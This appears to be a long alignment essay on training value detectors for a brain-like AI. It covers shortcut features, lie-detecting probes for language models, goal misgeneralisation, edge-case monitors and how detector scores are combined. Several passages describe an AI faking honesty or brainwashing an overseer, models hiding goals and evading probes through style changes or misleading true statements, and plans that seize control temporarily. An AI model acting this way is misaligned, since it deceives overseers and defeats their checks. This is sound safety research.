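Doris would be just as pleased by a convincing imitation of honesty, so an AI that wanted her admiration might fake honesty or brainwash her into adoring the AI. Byrnes considers this worry in light of his own experience. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, which suggests that his honesty depends on the risk of getting caught. But he pictures this even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing in public if he is sure he is right. He concludes that he mainly takes pride in being honest and correct.

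He adds that people can care what a cartoon character would think of them. Nobody can brainwash a character who doesn't exist, so this motive gives an AI no reason to seize power. His pessimistic counterargument is that people start behaving badly when they have unchecked power. Perhaps pride needs an occasional real chance of getting caught, and the introspection of one unusually scrupulous man can't settle whether it does.

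What the AI would take pride in depends on how the pride develops. Byrnes describes two paths, using the example of a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the person-first path, people he admires love wine, and he learns about it to win their approval. On the desire-first path, he loves the taste, comes to admire people who know about wine, and then takes pride in being like them.

On the person-first path, designers could choose whose approval the AI wants, but not how it tries to get it, and it may well be easier for the AI to learn to look honest than to be honest. Byrnes prefers the desire-first path, which would give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. It should then admire people who work things out and explain them truthfully, and take pride in doing the same.

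Byrnes thinks another mechanism may contribute. People often act as if others shared their enthusiasms, like an eight-year-old who begs a bored adult to watch him win a video game and is overjoyed when the adult gives in. If this tendency depends on a false belief, a clever AI would correct the belief and might lose the pride that came with it. Byrnes now suspects that the tendency comes from cross-talk between thoughts, which would make it more likely to last, but he is quite uncertain. He admits that the plan looks crazy and convoluted, and that nobody would have invented it without the human example.

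A detector trained on labelled film scenes could make the AI like honesty wherever it saw it. On its own, that is the dangerous preference about everyone's conduct, but combined with Approval Reward, it might lead the AI to admire honest people and want to be honest too. Byrnes thinks that watching videos can produce Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, which requires real people to talk to the AI and react to what it does. Their praise would then label the AI's own acts, but the AI might have fooled the people giving it.

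## Shortcut features and how to expose them

A detector may learn something that merely tends to accompany the quality the labellers have in mind, whether they label film scenes or the AI's own acts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. The evidence on shortcuts comes from image classifiers and language models.

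Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons could appear anywhere, because it had learned location. Shape would have fitted the training pictures equally well, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Animals also take shortcuts. Rats in one experiment seemed to tell apart subtle colours on the walls of a maze, but researchers found that they were smelling the paint.

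### What else goes with cruelty in a film

Film-makers want viewers to know who is cruel, so labelled scenes will contain many shortcuts.

| Shortcut feature | Why it predicts the label | Contrast cases |
|---|---|---|
| Shouting | Cruel characters are often loud | A calm threat; friends yelling at a football match |
| Tears | Victims cry | A victim too proud to cry; a happy bride who does |
| Moral vocabulary | Characters say "cruel" or "unfair" after a wrong | A theft nobody mentions; a swindler who praises honesty |
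| The villain's looks | Directors cast and dress villains to look sinister | A charming fraudster; a scarred man who returns a wallet |
| Camera style | Dim light and tilted shots often come before violence | An assault in bright sunshine; a surprise party filmed like a burglary |
| The labeller's habits | One strict person labelled every crime series | The same clip labelled by several people |

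A labeller's habits could distort a value detector even though the AI never sees the labellers. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could combine this with how common pneumonia was there. A value detector could similarly recognise a series by its theme tune and learn how strict that series' labeller was.

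Some of these features are fair evidence of harm. If someone is crying, they may well be hurt, and the AI's world-model should use the tears to work out what is happening. But the detector should respond to the conclusion that someone is hurt, not to the tears. Once the AI makes its own plans, it may know that a plan would hurt someone who never cries, and a detector that responds to tears would let that plan through.

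### Fifty clips in a thousand

Suppose people label 1,000 clips for harm. Half the clips are harmful, and the presence or absence of shouting matches the label in 95% of them all. The 50 exceptions are 25 clips of quiet cruelty and 25 of loud play. The table compares a detector that responds only to shouting with one that responds only to the AI's concept of harm. The AI is still learning about people, so it misjudges one clip in ten, whether loud or quiet.

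| Group | Clips | Accuracy of the shouting detector | Accuracy of the harm detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud and harmful | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Quiet cruelty | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Loud play | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Quiet and harmless | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| All clips | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would choose the wrong detector. Testing on another 1,000 clips from the same films would give the same result, because shouting would accompany harm in those too. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that testing on data from the same source as the training data can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. They also warn that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

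The table exposes the problem only because somebody thought to sort the clips by shouting. If they had sorted by something unrelated, such as whether the scene is indoors, the shouting detector would have scored about 95% in every group. Sorting by every suspect feature at once quickly becomes impractical. Six features, each present or absent, and a yes-or-no label would give 2⁷ = 128 groups, with only about eight clips in each.

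Small groups of clips also give rough estimates. If a detector correctly labels 80% of quiet cruelty, its score on 25 clips could easily be anywhere from 64% to 96%. Designers should therefore search for more such clips for testing.

### Why the easy feature wins

A detector trained on all 1,000 clips could use both features. If the AI judged harm correctly in every clip, the 50 exceptions would train the detector to ignore shouting, because a weight of 1 on harm and 0 on shouting would fit every label. But when the AI misjudges one clip in ten, the weights with the smallest squared error are about 0.32 on harm and 0.68 on shouting. Quiet cruelty then scores 0.32 and loud play 0.68, even when the AI has understood both scenes. With a cut-off of 0.5, this detector makes exactly the same mistakes as one that responds only to shouting.

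These weights are already the best fit, so more clips with the same mixture would not change them. Once the AI's concept of harm had improved enough to predict harm more reliably than shouting does, it would get the larger weight.

Shouting is easier to learn than harm, however. An AI can represent a loud noise clearly even early in its development, whereas harm depends on what people want, know and expect, and the learning rule gives very little credit to concepts that are only weakly represented. Researchers call the tendency to settle on easy features simplicity bias. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) observes that deep networks tend to learn easier features instead of the ones that define an object whenever the easier ones are enough to classify it correctly.

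Geirhos and colleagues argue that classifiers also learn shortcuts because they only have to tell categories apart, so they can ignore how the parts of a typical example fit together. For instance, standard image classifiers may label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. A brain-like AI should do better, because its world-model learns by predicting whole scenes, which favours representing what people want as well as how loudly they speak. But its value detectors would still be classifiers, so they could rely on shouting to detect harm even if the world-model contained a good concept of harm.

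### Birds on the wrong background

Quiet cruelty is a rare group of the kind researchers have studied for years, often using pictures of birds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, made by placing photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. Most birds appeared on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network classified 97.3% of the test pictures correctly, but only 60.0% of those in its worst group.

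The same thing happened when the network had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. It was right 94.8% of the time on average and 41.1% in the worst group. In a test of whether one sentence contradicted another, words such as "never" were a shortcut for contradiction, and accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

All three networks had correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. They had apparently memorised the exceptions without learning the general rule. A detector could therefore get every training clip right, including those showing quiet cruelty, and still rely on shouting to classify new ones.

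### Lie detectors for language models

The existing tools most similar to value detectors are probes that detect lies in language models. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in how the released code set the cut-off. When they corrected the error, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

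Earlier probes failed at a much simpler task, judging statements that contain the word "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about animals, cities and other subjects. The probes correctly judged 81–83% of new statements about scientific facts, but only 37–41% of negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to 53–60%.

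The same study also tested a method that needs no labels. It looks for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores adding up to 1, as a measure of truth should. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and it usually learned only which sentences contained a negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a truth probe could learn, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Better examples can rule out some of these, but people can only label statements they are sure about. The labelling scheme has the same limitation, because people are most confident when labelling the kindness that is easiest to see.

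Examples for testing a lie detector are also hard to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that many supposed lies by language models may be something else. A model might deceive by reflex, as an opossum plays dead, without intending anyone to believe anything. It might also be playing a role. When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, its answer to the president included stage directions about its own posture. A prompt may even change what the model believes. When told it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini maintained this so firmly that Smith and colleagues think its belief about its identity had changed.

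Scriptwriters' labels avoid much of this difficulty for films, but somebody still has to establish what the AI believed in order to label its own statements.

Cooney and colleagues tried to establish this for language models. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user was a woman, and kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief it was denying. They tested three detectors that did not read the reasoning. The detectors' median accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, was 81–85% for lies that a prompt had requested but only 50–65% for lies the models had learned in training. Chance is 50%. The models were not trained to evade detectors, and such training might have lowered the scores further.

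A change of writing style alone can also defeat a probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports ranking scores of at least 0.998 on ordinary test data, where the score measures how often a probe ranks a deceptive answer above an honest one. The scores collapsed when the style changed.

Even a perfect lie detector could miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Saying something false is therefore a shortcut feature for deception, and a detector that had learned it would fail to flag a plan to mislead someone with carefully chosen true statements.

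More recently, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported a much more encouraging result in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 types, half of which contained a statement that the speaker had reason to know was false. They then tested the probes on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one was lying, so the words of the denial could not reveal which one it was. Their most complex probe had a ranking score of 0.995, in a setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective.

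Part of the explanation may be that Hollinsworth and colleagues removed several shortcuts from the training data. They controlled for conversation length and the number of messages, and made sure that a probe couldn't identify lies by whether the model had written the text itself. In many tests, they compared the probe's score when the model answered "Yes" with its score when the model answered "No" to the same question, which cancels anything the two versions share. But the probe was also a small neural network that read many layers and words at once, so the result weakens the case for always keeping detectors simple. Most of the training conversations were artificial, and the probes are designed to detect false statements rather than misleading truths.

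### When designers know the shortcut

The most direct remedy for a suspected shortcut is to add contrast cases. To stop a detector relying on shouting, for example, designers would add clips of quiet cruelty and loud play until shouting no longer predicted harm.

The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues shows how much this can help. They trained it partly on answers that conflicted with instructions. Its other training examples, plain statements and their negations, were the same types used to train an existing lie probe. The table gives ranking scores for Llama 3.3 70B on four tests in which something that usually goes with truth goes with falsehood instead. In the persona test, every answer follows an instruction to play a character. The obedience test is the one with the square brackets. In the likelihood test, earlier examples make the false answer more probable. In the belief test,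 a character privately believes something false but is not instructed to say it.

| Training examples | Persona | Likelihood | Belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Pairs of true and false replies to the same conversation | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Plain and negated statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

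A score near 0 means the probe was almost always backwards. The new probe's perfect score for obedience is not very surprising, since its training included a similar conflict. Its improvement on the persona test is better evidence, because its training did not include those characters. But von Klinski and colleagues expect that other shortcuts remain. On Gemma 4, a probe based on asking the model whether it has just lied scored almost perfectly on the last three tests but only 0.171 on the persona test, so something else must have caused its errors there.

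Designers can also rewrite a scene to flip its label. In one version, a man screams at a child to get out of the road because a lorry is coming. In the other, there is no lorry and he wants to frighten the child. Both versions have the same shouting, tears, faces and camera angles, so none of these can explain the difference between the labels. The method also controls for shortcuts nobody has noticed, as long as they stay the same in both versions.

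This doesn't work for a feature that changes along with the label. The probe in the second row of the table is an example. Its training set, the largest among the existing probes, had 129,776 replies, with a true and a false reply following the same conversation. The probe therefore could not use the prompt as a shortcut, and its score on the persona answers barely changed when true and false answers had the same prompt. But it failed the obedience test, perhaps because its false training replies also broke the model's usual instructions to be honest.

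Varying a feature can help even if designers can't list every form it might take. When Kumar trained probes on text in several styles, the probes' average ranking scores recovered to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles missing from the training data. For value detectors, film-makers could make the same scene as a thriller, a comedy and a cartoon.

If exceptions are hard to find, designers can make each one they have count more in training. In the 1,000-clip example, each clip of quiet cruelty or loud play would count 19 times, so that all four groups had equal influence. The detector's best weights would then be about 0.87 on harm and 0.07 on shouting. Accuracy on the 50 exceptions would rise from 0% to 90%, while average accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%.

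Sagawa and colleagues used a related method, which adjusts the network to minimise

max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

so that training concentrates on whichever group is currently doing worst. By itself, this made no difference to worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs. The network had memorised the training pictures, so no group was doing badly. The method worked when training stopped early, before the network could memorise the exceptions. Worst-group accuracy then reached 86.0% for the birds, 88.3% for the celebrities and 77.7% for the sentences. Average accuracy was between one and four points lower than with ordinary training.

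Preventing memorisation without weighting the groups can lower worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues heavily penalised large weights in an ordinary network, its worst-group accuracy on the birds fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. A simple value detector can't memorise much either, so it may depend on shortcuts more than the 60.0% suggests, and it may benefit more from weighting the groups.

Weighting requires somebody to record whether each training clip contains the shortcut, and with incomplete records it can do worse than ordinary training. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) tested this on Waterbirds. Ordinary training got 60% of the rare combinations right. Worst-group training got 83% with complete records but only about 44% with incomplete ones. A method designed for incomplete records got about 65%.

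A less demanding option is to retrain only the last layer of a network, using a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. A value detector is like a last layer on top of the world-model, so designers would refit its weights on a balanced set of clips. This can't help if the world-model has no separate concept of harm.

The balanced clips must also be varied. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that last-layer retraining became much less accurate on coloured digits when the make-up of the rare group changed. If every clip of quiet cruelty showed a sarcastic husband, the retrained detector might still miss a cold letter from a landlord.

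### When nobody has spotted it

Designers who don't know what the shortcut is can look for the examples it gets wrong. One method trains a network normally, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a new network that gives those examples more weight. The method doesn't require sorting the training data into groups, though researchers often use a sorted set to choose the settings. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that, compared with ordinary training on the celebrity photographs, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 79.7% but lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 87.8%.

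A shouting detector would misclassify exactly the 50 exceptions among the 1,000 clips, which are the ones designers need to find. But if 3% of the labels were wrong at random, about 77 clips would appear to be misclassified, 29 of them only because of a wrong label. Giving all 77 more weight would also teach the detector the labellers' mistakes.

Consistent labelling mistakes are worse than random ones. If skilful liars had fooled the labellers, a good lie detector would appear to be wrong about exactly the skilful lies, and the method would give those wrong labels extra weight.

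Another approach is to train several detectors that must all fit the labels but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled scenes. Suppose that shouting and harm always occur together in the labelled scenes, but the unlabelled ones include some quiet cruelty and loud play. Two detectors can then disagree, with one responding to shouting and the other to harm. People would label a few of the scenes on which the detectors differ most, such as one in which a woman calmly burns her sister's letters, and these labels would show which detector to keep. The disagreements would also reveal the shortcut, so nobody would need to name it in advance.

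Nobody has tried this with value detectors, and two detectors would probably be too few. If harm and six shortcuts all fitted the labels, and each detector learned a different one of these seven features at random, one of the detectors would learn harm only two times in seven. The real odds would probably be worse, because detectors favour easy features. The unlabelled film must also contain exceptions to the shortcuts, or the detectors will have nothing relevant to disagree about. People can settle a disagreement only if they can judge the scene, so a scene with a lie that fools every viewer would still need a label from the scriptwriter.

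## Situations that no label covered

Even if every label were correct and the detectors had learned no shortcut that anyone could find, the AI would still think about situations unlike any in the clips. It would meet some in the world and invent others, because people want such an AI for its new ideas. A detector scores thoughts, so a strange situation can cause trouble as soon as the AI imagines it. The evidence comes from agents that play small video games, and the proposed remedies are mostly theoretical.

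Suppose a harm detector is trained on ordinary footage, in which everyone who can be hurt has both a living body and experiences. Like helping and warm music, these two features are always active together, so each gets a weight of 0.5 if both weights start at zero. The AI later considers deleting a copy of somebody's mind that runs on a computer. If the copy has experiences but no body, the detector outputs 0.5, halfway between harmless and harmful. The training labels were correct, but they left open whether deleting such a copy is harmful. Science fiction could supply the missing contrast case, but only because writers have already thought of it.

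Byrnes has the same worry about human flourishing. No possible future would match the AI's concept of it perfectly, so a powerful AI would look for the closest match. It might stop human society from ever changing, because change would make the match worse. It might even replace people with an endless game of The Sims, a video game about simulated families, if that matched the concept better than anything it could arrange for real people. He offers these as random examples and thinks the result might also be fine.

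### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of the screen, dodges monsters and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward had always been for the coin, so the fault was in what the training levels covered.

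The agent's critic, the part most like a value detector, gave much higher value estimates near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then let agents pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic and the actor had learned different wrong goals, so an agent could misbehave even if its critic were right. A brain-like AI should have less of this problem, because it would check the valence of each plan before acting.

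It is hard to guess which goal an agent will pursue when training leaves the choice open. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more in its mazes.

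Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a single score for how much the agent seemed to want it, and these scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences about objects they had not seen in training. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. If both goals shared a feature, the agents put less value on whatever was new in the second goal, much as the early weight on "seems honest" blocked the later concept of honesty. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from the training history, which is encouraging, but their objects differed only in colour and shape.

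### How many exceptions are enough

A few exceptions in training can change what an agent pursues. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go to it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) suggests that the exceptions don't have to cover every case. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

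But the necessary share varies. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) point out that the CoinRun experiment didn't test any share between zero and 2%. They built three maze games in which a mouse could learn a wrong goal, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is. With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in two of the games until about 10% of the levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In the third game, about 1% was enough.

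If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that ignores it loses at most 1% of the available reward, and training may end before correcting so small a loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that look for levels with high regret, defined as

regret = best possible score − the agent's score

A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods keep returning to those levels. The strongest version calculated the best possible score exactly, and it worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When the software had to estimate the best score from experience, one method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. The methods also need a way to find or create levels that distinguish the goals.

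For a value detector, the equivalent of regret would be the gap between its score and the correct label. Designers can't use that gap to choose which scenes to label, because they would need the labels to calculate it. The method also assumes that the reward is right in the rare levels, but human labellers may be least reliable in the strangest scenes.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose a detector makes no errors in 3,000 independent test situations. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is

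(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. Designers can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the error rate. If the AI judges a million thoughts a day, that still allows about 1,000 errors a day. The real number could be far lower, but the test can't establish that.

Lowering the bound to one error a day would take about three million tests without an error. If each test is a 30-second clip watched by one person, that is 25,000 hours of viewing, which a large company could afford. But the clips also have to be independent. If 3,000 clips come from 300 episodes, and the detector is either right or wrong about a whole episode, there are only 300 independent tests and the bound is about 1%.

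The bound also applies only to the kinds of situations tested. If one thought in 1,000 is of a kind that no test included, the AI will have 1,000 such thoughts a day, and the detector could be wrong about every one. The CoinRun agents could have passed any number of tests with the coin at the end of the level. The bound would be even less reliable for an AI that searches for high-scoring plans, because its thoughts would not be a random sample.

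### Signs of an edge case

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could monitor the AI's thoughts and notice when its concepts were breaking down. He suggests four signs it could look for. The examples and weaknesses in this table are illustrations.

| Sign | Example | When it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A detector is uncertain | Its plausible scores for a plan range from 0.1 to 0.9 | The detector is confidently wrong |
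| Detectors diverge in a new way | A plan scores very high for both helpfulness and harm | The plan activates nothing that any detector has learned |
| The reward prediction error keeps changing sign | A plan seems better than expected when the AI thinks of the cure, and worse when it thinks of the patients' consent | The AI attends only to the cure |
| The world-model is confused | The AI's picture of the situation is one it considers very improbable | The AI understands the situation well, but nobody has labelled anything like it |

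Whether the first sign appears depends on the detectors' starting weights. If designers train ten copies of the harm detector from weights of zero, all ten will give the deletion of the computer mind a score of 0.5, and their agreement will look like confidence. Suppose instead that one copy starts with weights of 0.8 on "living body" and 0 on "experiences", and another starts with 0 and 0.8. The learning rule adds 0.1 to every weight, so the first copy ends with 0.9 and 0.1, and the second with 0.1 and 0.9. Both give ordinary injuries a score of 1, but the first scores the deletion at 0.1 and the second at 0.9.

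As in the search for unknown shortcuts, designers should next label the scenes on which the copies disagree. If people label scenes of harm to computer minds as 1 and mix them with the old clips, both copies will move to a weight of 0 on "living body" and 1 on "experiences". A living body without experiences would then score 0, so the detector would report no harm in ending life support for a permanently unconscious patient, even though people disagree on that question and nobody had asked it.

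### Agents that ask for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested something like the first sign in CoinRun. When an agent trained with the coin at the end was unsure what to do, it could get an action from an expert agent trained with coins in random places. This improved its results, but the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unusual place.

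Trinh and colleagues also tried software that flags unfamiliar inputs. When it read the agent's internal state, it did better than the uncertainty measures, but only about as well as asking for help at random. To find out whether better timing was possible, they trained two more programs on the altered levels themselves. The program that read the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program that read the agent's internal state asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin.

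A brain-like AI's world-model learns by predicting whole scenes, so a coin in the wrong place should cause a prediction error. The AI's value detectors could still fail to respond to the coin, as the critic did. Prediction error in the world-model may therefore be a more useful warning than uncertainty in a detector.

The results in other environments are also mixed. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) used 19 environments to compare 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert. No method was consistently best, and a substantial gap remained between their results and the best possible ones.

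Danesh and colleagues had to choose among candidate policies without seeing the test conditions, so they compared them in a simulation, with the trained agent as the expert and a weaker agent, trained on fewer tasks, as the beginner. Designers could test a monitor for value detectors in a similar way. For example, they could leave every hospital scene out of the training and check whether the monitor responded to the first one the AI saw. This would test the monitor only on gaps that people could think of.

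### Treating doubt as bad

The simplest response to an edge case is to make the thought's valence negative, so that the AI drops the plan. Byrnes calls this conservatism. But the AI may then do nothing, because every plan seems too uncertain. He considers this paralysis dangerous only if the AI is in charge during an emergency, such as a fire on an aeroplane, and a hesitant AI could still do useful work, such as designing a safer successor.

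If caution kept the AI from getting anything done, its programmers would probably keep turning the caution down until it did. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous thoughts and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If each step independently carried that 5% risk of a false alarm, a harmless plan with 100 steps would have only a 0.6% chance of getting through. To let half of such plans through, the programmers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.7% per step. If the monitor's readings for dangerous and ordinary thoughts follow bell curves of equal width, it would then catch only about 68% of the dangerous ones. The AI would seem much improved, because people would notice its completed plans more easily than the missing warnings.

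A more selective check might reduce this pressure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets to themselves and have an estimator that can reject targets they can't reach. But the estimator could still accept a harmful plan that would work.

### Asking for a label

Byrnes would prefer an AI that gathered information to reduce its doubts while staying cautious about those that remained. In one version, the monitor shuts the AI down when it reaches an edge case and prints out its internal activity. Programmers then work out what the AI was thinking and assign that thought a valence by hand. He considers this unrealistic, because interpretability tools probably won't be good enough. An AI's unfamiliar thought may be very hard to show to anyone, whereas people can look at a picture that an image classifier couldn't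 classify.

The workload would depend on how many thoughts the monitor referred to people. If it referred 0.1% of a million thoughts a day, and each took five minutes to answer, about ten people working full time could handle them. At 1%, it would take about a hundred.

The people might also give a bad answer because they don't know what to ask. In an example from John Wentworth, someone designs a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. Someone with good values could approve that plan.

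Alternatively, the AI could want to ask its supervisor, as a helpful person does. It could then use all its intelligence to notice edge cases and explain them clearly. But its wish to ask would depend on a learned concept that also has edge cases. For example, the supervisor might be drunk, or the AI might ask a leading question. This version of conservatism therefore relies on the AI's motives, even though conservatism was supposed to protect people if those motives were wrong.

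Paul Christiano has argued that a roughly helpful AI would correct itself, because it would want to change its own preferences in the direction people would like. Byrnes is uncertain but leans towards pessimism. If the AI's idea of what it means for people to want something drifted, he isn't convinced that its helpfulness would correct the drift.

### Extending the concept

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at the company Aligned AI, is more optimistic. He and others propose concept extrapolation, which *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from one context to a more general one.

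*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on the coin problem. The agent first learned from levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 altered levels without rewards. A program compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate goals, which amounted to reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. A person could choose the right goal by looking at one picture for each. The agent then practised on altered levels, using the chosen goal as its reward.

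| Agent | Share of altered levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps moving right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| Agent pursuing the average of both goals | 65.4% |
| Agent pursuing the goal a person chose | 71.7% |

So one human choice made a real difference. But the algorithm is proprietary and its owners ran the test, which makes the result harder to check. The agent also had images from the altered levels, and there were only two candidate goals, which a person could tell apart at a glance.

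When nobody can choose for it, an AI might act like the third agent in the table, but simply averaging the scores for each goal can go badly wrong. Suppose one goal is to make people happy and the other is to make videos of happy people. A plan that scores 0 on people and 10 on videos averages 5, so it beats a plan that scores 4 on both. Adding the logarithms of the scores would reverse the ranking, because the logarithm tends to minus infinity as a score approaches zero. Even with this change, the AI would put much of its effort into videos that nobody wanted.

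Human flourishing is harder than the coin because there is no agreed answer. Byrnes asks what it would mean in a future with superintelligent octopuses and people merged with computers. If someone told him about minds running on computers and asked whether he cared about their welfare, he says he would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all notice which thoughts set off his innate sense of caring. An AI with human-like drives could do the same, but building one means taking the social-instinct route.

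Wentworth thinks the AI wouldn't need such drives, only a model of human reasoning good enough to work out what value people would place on these minds. Byrnes doubts that caring can be separated so neatly from the rest of human thought. He thinks the model would amount to a human-like AI inside the first one, and if the inner AI wanted something bad or stupid, the outer one might not be able to recognise that and stop it.

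## Turning detector outputs into motivation

Once detector outputs determine valence, the AI will look for plans that raise those outputs, and some of the plans it finds will score higher than they should. Gaps in the labels therefore matter more than they would if the AI came across them only by chance. The arguments about how a brain-like AI would respond are theoretical, and the experiments are on agents that play text games and on language models trained to get high scores from another model.

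### From several scores to one valence

Each detector gives a thought its own score, but the thought has only one valence, so the programmers have to write code that combines the scores. (This is separate from how the valences of a thought's parts add up.) Byrnes thinks just adding the scores is probably a bad answer, because a plan could do terribly on all but one of the safety detectors and make up for it with an extremely high score on the last. He would apply strongly diminishing returns, minimum thresholds or both before adding, though he says he doesn't have much of an opinion on the details.

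Suppose the AI is comparing two plans for designing solar panels. Plan A is honest and should bring a modest improvement. It scores 0.9 for honesty, 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.5 for the task. Plan B wins a huge research budget by lying about early results, and it scores 0.1, 0.9 and 5.0. (As in the example of faint helping, a score can be higher than any label.)

| How the code combines the scores | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
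|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 2.3 | 6.0 | B |
| Adds their square roots | 2.60 | 3.50 | B |
| Adds their natural logarithms | −0.90 | −0.80 | B |
| Adds 1 − e^(−3 × score) for each | 2.64 | 2.19 | A |
| Rejects honesty below 0.7, then adds | 2.3 | Rejected | A |

Square roots and logarithms both give diminishing returns, but a high enough task score can still outweigh plan B's dishonesty. With logarithms, plan B wins whenever its task score is above 4.5. In the fourth rule, no detector can contribute more than 1, so no task score can make up for the dishonesty. The threshold has the same effect and is easier to understand.

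A threshold also has a drawback, because the AI would tend to choose plans that are only just honest enough, where a small error in the detector matters most. For example, a plan that scored 0.71 for honesty, 0.9 for harmlessness and 5.0 for the task would pass and then easily beat plan A. Designers could combine a threshold with a cap on the task score.

Designers also have to decide what each detector should score. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI wants lots of paperclips but also wants humans to remain in control, and it picks a plan that does well on both. The detector for human control has to score the whole course of the plan. If it scored only the final result, a plan in which the AI takes control away from people and hands it back at the end could still score well.

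### A conscience for game-playing agents

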